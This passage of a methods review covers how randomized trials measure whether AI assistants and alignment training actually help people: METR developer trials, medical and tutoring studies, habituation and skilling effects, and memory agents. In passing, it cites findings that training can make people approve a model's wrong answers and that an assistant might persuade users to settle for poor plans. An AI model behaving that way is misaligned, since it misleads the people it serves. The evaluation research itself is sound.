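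METR came close to a checkpoint trial in its November pilot, which gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that users of Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain, but the two models may differ in more than their alignment training, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of that training.

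### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing more lines of code or splitting one job into several.

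Developers in the trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged whether AI was saving them time. Surveys that ask people how much time they saved are therefore poor evidence of actual savings.

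Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted less than 44 percent of what it generated. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to contribute than it might for a newcomer. Some found the work less tiring with AI, a benefit that completion time doesn't measure.

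METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates, in which a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
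| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. If these are 95 percent intervals and the estimates are independent, the change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is about 2.3 standard errors, so AI had probably become more helpful. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data don't reliably show how large the effect is, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

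Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, or 31 percent of the total time. If the developer holds back those three, the trial will estimate a saving of 10 percent. The coin toss makes a fair comparison only for the tasks the developer submitted. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

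Two other problems affected even the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

METR proposes six ways to continue the research. Each solves part of the problem and has a drawback of its own:

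| Proposal | What it would improve | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people would accept working without AI | Short trials can't cover long projects |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |
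| Giving everyone the same task | Nobody can choose tasks that suit AI | The task may not resemble their own work |
| Records of actual AI use | They include the heaviest users | No random assignment |
| Better questionnaires | They are cheap and can reach many people | People misjudge their own time savings |
| Tests of agents working alone | No recruitment | No people |

METR has since tried some of these. The November pilot gave everyone the same task, and in a survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and value. The distinction matters because people with an agent may take on different work. For example, someone who uses AI to compare 40 hotels instead of four hasn't saved time, but may have a better holiday.

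### A medical trial with the public

An agent can be good at a task and still not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name possible medical conditions and choose one of five courses of action, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

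When the models got the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

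The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of their conversations with people, compared with 95 percent when working alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out necessary information. People then named a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 percentage points less often than the models had mentioned one in conversation. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34 percent were right, and people listed 1.3, of which 39 percent were right. People were therefore hardly better at picking the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

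More medical knowledge would barely reduce either loss. An assistant could reduce the first by asking about symptoms, as a doctor does, and the second by making clear which possibility matters most. Alignment training could plausibly teach both behaviors, but a test of the model alone would miss the improvement. A test with simulated patients would also have missed the problem, since the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time.

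The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. Its participants were also playing a role, like the people who played τ-bench customers, and could forget details that a real patient wouldn't. Its method is still useful because testing the model alone, people with the model, and people without it can show whether a failure comes from the model's knowledge or from the conversation.

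### One model with different instructions

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested how much an assistant's behavior matters when its knowledge stays the same. Adults in the United States used a chatbot in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every group had the same interface and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the hidden instructions differed. The control version had brief instructions to answer health questions without diagnosing or recommending treatment. The structured version asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect, and helped them list questions for the doctor. Tan and colleagues combined the results from its standard and concise forms because the two performed similarly.

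| Outcome | Control | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Patients felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients were satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians rated the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

Three clinicians who didn't know the study's design gave the ratings in the last row. Their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so neither can replace the other. A patient may feel ready with a list of questions that omits the most important one.

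The results are encouraging but less certain than they look. Only 79 surveys came from the control group, so a 95 percent interval for the 17-point difference in feeling prepared runs from about 5 to 29 points. Tan and colleagues also excluded some conversations after random assignment, including those that weren't about health. They kept 50 percent of the people who had started using the structured version but only 42 percent of those who had started with the control. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The instructions can influence what people talk about, so the remaining groups may no longer be fully comparable.

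The trial also can't show whether the appointments went better. Tan and colleagues sent a survey two weeks later, but received answers for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

A developer can use this design to test a behavior inexpensively before any training. If instructions to ask about walking make travelers' plans better, it may be worth training the model to ask. If they don't, the behavior may not help, or the model may have followed the instructions badly. In the CollabLLM study, for instance, the prompt slowed people down, while training the model to collaborate saved them time. The same design can test the effects of training by comparing different checkpoints instead of different instructions.

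### What people do with an agent's work

Satisfaction ratings depend on what people say about an agent. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, also recorded what they did with its work. Fifty professionals from 40 occupations brought problems from their own jobs and worked on them with Claude, and sometimes other AI tools, in two sessions of about an hour each. The screen recordings run to 115 hours. Two annotators labelled what happened to 692 of the agents' outputs:

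| What the professional did | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it as it was | 456 | 65.9% |
| Modified it before using it | 132 | 19.1% |
| Rejected it | 104 | 15.0% |

Participants rated their satisfaction 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85 percent of sessions, although about a third of the labelled outputs needed changes or went unused. Tracking whether participants adopt each output, and with what changes, therefore reveals problems that a session rating can hide and shows which output caused them. It also captures work done outside the chat. In one session, Claude delivered a floor plan in about five minutes. The plan would look finished from the chat log alone, but the architect, who liked the zoning, spent 14 minutes rebuilding the walls in another program to fix the lobby and storage areas.

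Models can't yet reliably predict how people will use an output or how satisfied they will be with it. GPT-6 had an F1 score of 51.3 percent when predicting whether people would adopt, modify or reject an output, and its predictions of their satisfaction had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ratings.

However, adoption doesn't show that the work was good. If Maria books the hotel her assistant recommends, she has adopted its advice, even if the hotel has no lift. Wen and colleagues found that training a model can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers, and training could raise adoption in the same way. A rejected suggestion can also be useful, for example if a plan for Seville helps Maria realize she doesn't want to go there.

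The adoption rate also depends on what counts as an output. If an agent delivers an itinerary in 20 pieces, the user may adopt 19 and reject one, but the same itinerary delivered whole would count as a single modified output. Hayati and colleagues labelled only outputs that people visibly acted on, so the total may leave out suggestions they silently ignored. Because everyone had an agent, the study can't show whether they would have done better without one. In a checkpoint trial, adoption would be a poor main outcome but a good way to find out why one version saved more time.

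### A trial of two checkpoints

No trial described here combines everything needed to test whether alignment training helps people with long tasks. A suitable one could recruit people who are about to plan their own trip. Before random assignment, each person writes down the dates, the budget, what would make the plan good enough, and how long they expect planning to take. Half then work with the checkpoint from before the alignment training, and half with the one from after it. The controls match those of the core experiment described earlier, including equally careful prompts and an equal amount of ordinary training for the earlier checkpoint.

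This design avoids most of METR's selection problem, because nobody has to work without AI. Maria has no reason to keep a difficult trip out of the trial if she will get an assistant either way. She might still use her own assistant at home if the one in the trial disappoints her. That would make the two checkpoints look more alike than they are, so the researchers should ask about such use and record it.

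Assigning each person to one checkpoint is better than assigning each task separately, because someone who learns to mention walking distances while using one checkpoint will probably mention them to the other. People's habits can also change with repeated use. Only 51 of the 274 trials reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) took this into account.

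The developers in METR's trial always knew whether they were using AI, and they expected it to help. A checkpoint trial can blind participants to which version is newer by giving both versions the same name and interface. Participants who use only one version may notice that it asks a lot of questions, but they have nothing to compare it with. At the end they should guess which version they had, as blinded annotators should. The model's developer must keep both versions unchanged until the last participant finishes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists model updates during a study among the threats to a causal conclusion.

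If researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false effect. Before the trial begins, they should therefore publicly register one main outcome, the planned analysis, and how they will handle dropouts. A sensible main outcome is the active time a person spends before they have a plan that meets their own written standard. The analysis should include everyone. If someone abandons the assistant partway through, the researchers should find out how they finished the plan and count that time too.

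Trials should measure the quality of the plans as well as the time taken, because time alone would favor an assistant that persuades people to settle for a poor plan. The blinded experts described in the previous section should grade the final plans in a common format, without seeing the chats, and check the bookings against the person's original description. Automatic checks are not enough. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. The travelers should also rate the plans, since the clinicians and patients in the appointment study judged different things.

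**Time and checking effort.** The total has to include reading, checking and repairing. Here are invented averages for planning one trip, in minutes:

| Activity | Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the assistant | 70 | 95 |
| Reading and checking its work | 120 | 75 |
| Repairing the plan | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 280 | 220 |

The newer checkpoint saves an hour, but a study that counted only the time people spent writing would find it 25 minutes slower. A study should count the time Maria spends waiting for the assistant, but not the time she spends cooking dinner while it searches. It should also count other people's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that coding agents made programmers more productive, but part of the gain disappeared because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code. The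 companies weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it is a good reason to ask whether Maria's father also had to check the plan.

**Size.** Working times vary widely, so researchers should compare their logarithms and adjust for each person's forecast, as METR did. If tasks are independent, METR's first interval implies a remaining standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.62 in log time. The earlier formula for comparing two checkpoints then becomes $n \approx 16\,\sigma^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in log time. With one trip per person, detecting a 20 percent reduction in time takes about 120 people per checkpoint, and detecting a 10 percent reduction takes about 550. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would require about 1.7 times as many people. The studies in the interviews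 by Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split between two checkpoints, could reliably detect only a reduction of about 28 percent or more.

A third group without AI would show how much the assistant helps overall. To limit the selection problem, researchers can ask all participants beforehand whether they would accept working without AI. Those who would are assigned to one of the three groups, and everyone else to one of the two checkpoints. The comparison between AI and no AI then applies only to people willing to work without it, but the comparison between checkpoints still includes everyone. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, METR (2026) puts the cost of one large biology trial at 1.9 million dollars, but notes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A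 developer already paying for a trial of AI against no AI could therefore add an earlier checkpoint for relatively little.

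## Does the help last over weeks and months?

Maria will probably use her assistant for more than one trip, and its effect on her may change over time. She may learn which suggestions to check, so it helps her more on the third trip than on the first. She may also stop checking altogether, or forget how to read a timetable because the assistant always does it for her. A trial that ends with the first plan can't detect these changes.

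### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by comparing people with different histories of use. Let $Y_t(\text{before}, \text{now})$ be the average outcome on the $t$-th task. The first entry is 1 if people had the tool on every earlier task and 0 if they had it on none. The second entry is 1 if they have it on this task. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

| Effect | Definition | What it compares |
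|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Always having the tool with never having it |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | $Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Using it for the first time with never having it |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)$ | Long use with first use |
| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | $Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Losing it after long use with never having had it |

Suppose travelers plan one trip a month, and researchers count how many plans work on the sixth trip. Here are some invented results:

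| | Sixth trip without the agent | Sixth trip with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First five trips without it | 60% | 72% |
| First five trips with it | 50% | 57% |

The immediate effect is 12 points, so a single session would make the agent look very helpful. The habituation effect is $57 - 72 = -15$ points, perhaps because regular users have stopped checking the agent's work. The global effect is the sum of the two, $12 - 15 = -3$ points, so regular users do slightly worse than if they had never had the agent. The skilling effect is $-10$ points, because regular users have also become worse at planning alone.

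A regular user would have a 60 percent success rate if they had never used the agent. With the agent, their rate is 57 percent, and it falls to 50 percent when they try a month without it. The user will conclude from this drop that the agent helps, which is true for the next trip but not over the long run. Researchers who study only regular users can make the same mistake.

Knowing whether an effect is positive or negative isn't enough to identify its cause. For example, a negative habituation effect can occur because people trust the tool too much, or because its errors have annoyed them so much that they ignore its good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which. If a tool hurts at first and helps later, they suggest letting people practice with it before they use it on real decisions.

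The global effect can also change without any habituation, since

$$\tau_t - \tau_1 = (\delta_t - \delta_1) + \Delta_t.$$

If the immediate effect was 15 points on the first trip, the global effect has fallen by 18 points by the sixth. Habituation accounts for 15 points of that fall. The other 3 come from first use helping less by the sixth trip, perhaps because everyone has become better at planning alone.

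### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs people with all four histories at each point in time. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design randomly assigns some people to always have the tool, some never to have it, some to start at various times and some to stop at various times. With three sessions, there are six groups:

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
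|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Start at 2 | None | Tool | Tool |
| Start at 3 | None | None | Tool |
| Stop at 2 | Tool | None | None |
| Stop at 3 | Tool | Tool | None |

In session 3, comparing "start at 3" with "never" gives the immediate effect, comparing "always" with "start at 3" gives the habituation effect, and comparing "stop at 3" with "never" gives the skilling effect. The groups that switched at session 2 contribute nothing to these estimates, so the design needs more people than a trial that measures only the global effect.

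A common alternative is to decide at random, for each task, whether a person gets the tool. Participants then never have the tool all the time, so they don't fully get used to it. Suppose a tool is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and constant use makes people agree with it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by $(2 \times 0.8 - 1) \times 20 = 12$ points. According to Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial that offers the tool on a random half of the questions will miss 6 of those points. If people instead learn to ignore a mostly correct tool, this kind of trial overstates the tool's benefit.

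The staggered design avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which people's trust in a tool grew over time. The staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately than task-by-task assignment only in trials with at least about 175 people when habituation was strong, and at least about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89 people.

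That review covered papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 51 of its 274 trials took changing habits into account, although all of them had participants who used an algorithm repeatedly. The count is approximate because an AI tool first classified the trials and a single human reviewer then changed the classification of 36, but most trials clearly ignored the question.

### When the agent converses and remembers

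The framework assumes that the tool gives one recommendation per decision and doesn't change during the trial, so researchers can record each recommendation even when they hide it. They can't do this with Maria's assistant, because its advice depends on what she writes, and what she writes depends on its earlier replies.

An agent with memory also changes as it learns about its user. Wang and Baiocchi note that the person and the agent then adapt to each other, and leave the problem to future work. One solution is to erase the memory for a random half of the regular users. The habituation effect then splits into two parts:

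$$\Delta = \underbrace{\big[Y(\text{regular user, erased}) - Y(\text{new user})\big]}_{\text{the person's adaptation}} + \underbrace{\big[Y(\text{regular user, kept}) - Y(\text{regular user, erased})\big]}_{\text{the value of the memory}}.$$

In the example, new users succeed 72 percent of the time and regular users 57 percent. If regular users succeed 51 percent of the time when the agent's memory is erased, then memory raises their success rate by 6 points and their own habits lower it by 21. Better memory software would then be a poor remedy for the decline. The researchers would have to warn people about the erasure, or some would fail only because they expected the agent to remember their plans.

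### Why tutor trials disagree

Education provides some of the best evidence on longer use, because schools already measure what students can do over months. But four recent trials of AI tutors found very different effects. The table gives these effects in standard deviations (SD) of students' scores.

| Trial | How students used the AI | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, during lessons that their teachers planned | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
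| Tennessee | By choice, during remedial mathematics practice | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| One US university | Through a tutor built into the course | Sections of the same course without it | −0.37 in final grades |
| 19 universities | Through tools that their own instructors designed | Classes that introduced such tools later | +0.32 on supervised exams |

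Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classes. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their math lessons. The teachers set the goals, had students work in pairs, and then led a class discussion. An outside company designed and ran the tests. The gain in test scores would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

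Students who started out stronger gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial ability, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The trial tested planned lessons, paired work and Gemini together, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed by itself. Google stresses that the teachers' part was essential.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years and found that students seldom used the AI tutor they were given. Randomly chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of practice days, and wrote to it in only 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a wrong answer. The gains were similar to those that earlier research found from Khan Academy without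 AI, so the extra practice may explain all of them.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same district, isolates the tutor's effect better because both groups used the same practice software. It found that students with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. Oreopoulos and Low describe the benefit on a test one week later as small and imprecise. Better answers during practice are therefore weak evidence of lasting learning.

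The university result was much worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Access to the tutor lowered grades, and it also reduced activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. When they included all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 SD, but that estimate was less certain. Students may have used the tutor instead of the course materials. Final grades often include coursework and participation, so the drop may partly reflect missed work rather than weaker knowledge.

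Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite among 7,200 students. Instructors built their own tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The trial randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools either immediately or at least a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59), and engagement did not clearly change.

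Li, Bray and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group with a centrally designed tool. The exams also differed from the other university's grades because the analysis included only exams where supervision prevented students from using AI. The researchers added this condition after the trial began, but it is sensible.

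The results fit the idea that AI helps when it adds to the work students do and hurts when it replaces that work. They don't establish it, because the trials also differ in age group, subject, model and test. Differences between research teams are a less likely explanation for the mixed results, since *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher in which an AI tutor engaged middle-school students but backfired with college students.

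A supervised exam after a term with AI measures the skilling effect because students take it without the tool. The 19-university trial therefore suggests that using AI for months can make people more capable when they work without it. The randomized trials described earlier, however, found a negative skilling effect after about ten minutes of help. Alignment training could affect whether the effect is positive or negative, because it can influence whether an assistant answers immediately or asks the person to try first.

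### Changes that ratings miss

People's work with an agent can change even when their opinion of it stays the same. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate for short weekly problem-solving sessions over five weeks. Nine teams had a version that challenged quick agreement, and eight had one that encouraged quiet members to contribute. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no memory of individual students.

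Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". But while teams using the encouraging version rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams rated theirs at the start, they rated it higher than the other teams did by the last session. A one-session trial would have favored the challenging version on both helpfulness and teamwork.

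The encouraging agent may have slowly taught teams to include everyone, or teams may have bonded over an irritating teammate. The second explanation has some support, because teams that found the agent less helpful improved more. Nixon and colleagues also changed both versions of the agent after the first session. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because both changed at the same time, but the same change could have helped one more than the other. No team worked without an agent, and nobody measured whether better-rated teamwork led to better solutions.

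Wellbeing can also change over weeks of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

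However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also can't show whether having a chatbot made people lonelier, because every group had one. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text, but these faded among heavy users, so a short trial of light use could have been misleading here too.

### Learning what a user prefers

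An agent that remembers past sessions should become easier to work with. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) test this in *MultiSessionCollab* with 100 simulated users. Each user solves 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session, and has three preferences about how the agent should help, such as short replies that end with the key points.

The user keeps a draft answer that the agent can't see, and updates it only when a reply is helpful and fits the preferences. If a reply violates a preference, the user restates that preference instead. The benchmark measures whether the final draft is correct, how often the user restated a preference, and how long the conversation lasted.

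After each session, the agent writes a reflection on what it learned about the user and updates its memory. It gets the whole memory at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant parts at every turn. Training rewards the agent for writing good reflections:

$$R(r, \varepsilon) = R_{\text{coverage}}(r, \varepsilon) + R_{\text{format}}(r).$$

Here $r$ is the reflection and $\varepsilon$ is the set of messages in which the user restated a preference. An LLM judge scores how completely the reflection covers those messages without inventing anything, and the second term rewards the required layout. For example, if Maria asks twice for prices in a table and once for fewer options, a reflection that records both wishes scores higher than one that records only the table. The agent writes several reflections for each conversation, and reinforcement learning makes the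 higher-scoring ones more likely.

The table gives the averages over all five subjects.

| Model | Version | Correct (%) | Restated preferences per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No memory | 36.2 | 2.67 |
| | Memory | 35.2 | 2.62 |
| | Memory and training | 39.6 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No memory | 34.0 | 2.63 |
| | Memory | 35.5 | 2.11 |
| | Memory and training | 36.8 | 1.85 |

Memory alone barely helped Qwen, but training made it useful. For Llama, memory accounted for most of the reduction in effort. Training added 4.4 and 1.3 points to the success rates with the memory design held fixed. The training included supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, and the training conversations came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the reward.

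Simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real user can learn something from a reply in the wrong style, whereas their simulated user never does. Their simulated users also state preferences openly and never change them. But if Maria travels alone next year, remembering to avoid every hill would make the agent less useful.

In a study with people, 19 participants completed three sessions with a memory agent and three with an ordinary one. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without, and the median in sessions that mixed writing, mathematics and coding was 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Participants also found the memory agent more personal, but noticed that it carried preferences over less well from one kind of task to another. The researchers gave them preferences to adopt, and the study took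 about an hour and a half per person. The study provides some evidence that memory saves effort, but it didn't test the training or show what happens over months.

### Separating training from access

| Study | What the researchers varied | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The four tutor trials | Access to AI, often along with how teachers used it | Eight weeks to two school years |
| AI teammate | The agent's role, using the same model | Five weeks |
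| Chatbot use and wellbeing | Text or voice, and the kind of conversation | Four weeks |
| MultiSessionCollab, with people | Memory | About 1.5 hours |
| MultiSessionCollab, in simulation | Memory, and training in how to write reflections | 20 simulated sessions per subject |

Only the simulation varied alignment training, and only for one narrow skill. Gemini's developer did replace 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial, but every class with access got the new model at once. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the new model from that of several weeks' practice.

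*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to comparing training. It randomly assigns students to different AI models, a human tutor or no tutor, and doesn't tell those with an AI which model they have. Every model uses the same pair of prompts. But the models can differ in pretraining as well as alignment training. The study also added models while it was running, and students who joined later may differ from those who joined earlier, so a fair comparison of two models should include only students who could have been assigned to either.

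Extending the trial of two checkpoints to several months would test the alignment training directly. Each traveler would keep one checkpoint for several trips and then plan a final trip alone. The difference between the two checkpoints' skilling effects is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} - \lambda_{\text{old}} = Y(\text{new before, none now}) - Y(\text{old before, none now}).$$

Both skilling effects include the same result for people who never had an agent, so that result cancels out when researchers compare the two checkpoints. They can therefore learn which checkpoint leaves people more capable without recruiting anyone to work for months without AI, which METR found difficult. They would still need a group without AI to learn whether either checkpoint leaves people less capable than they would have been without it.

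Including everyone in the analysis matters even more over several months, because more people will drop out. Suppose a model checkpoint saves three travelers 4, 3 and 2 hours per trip but adds 1 hour for a fourth. The average saving is 2 hours. If the fourth traveler drops out after the first trip and is left out of the analysis, the average rises to 3 hours, even though the checkpoint has not become more helpful to anyone.
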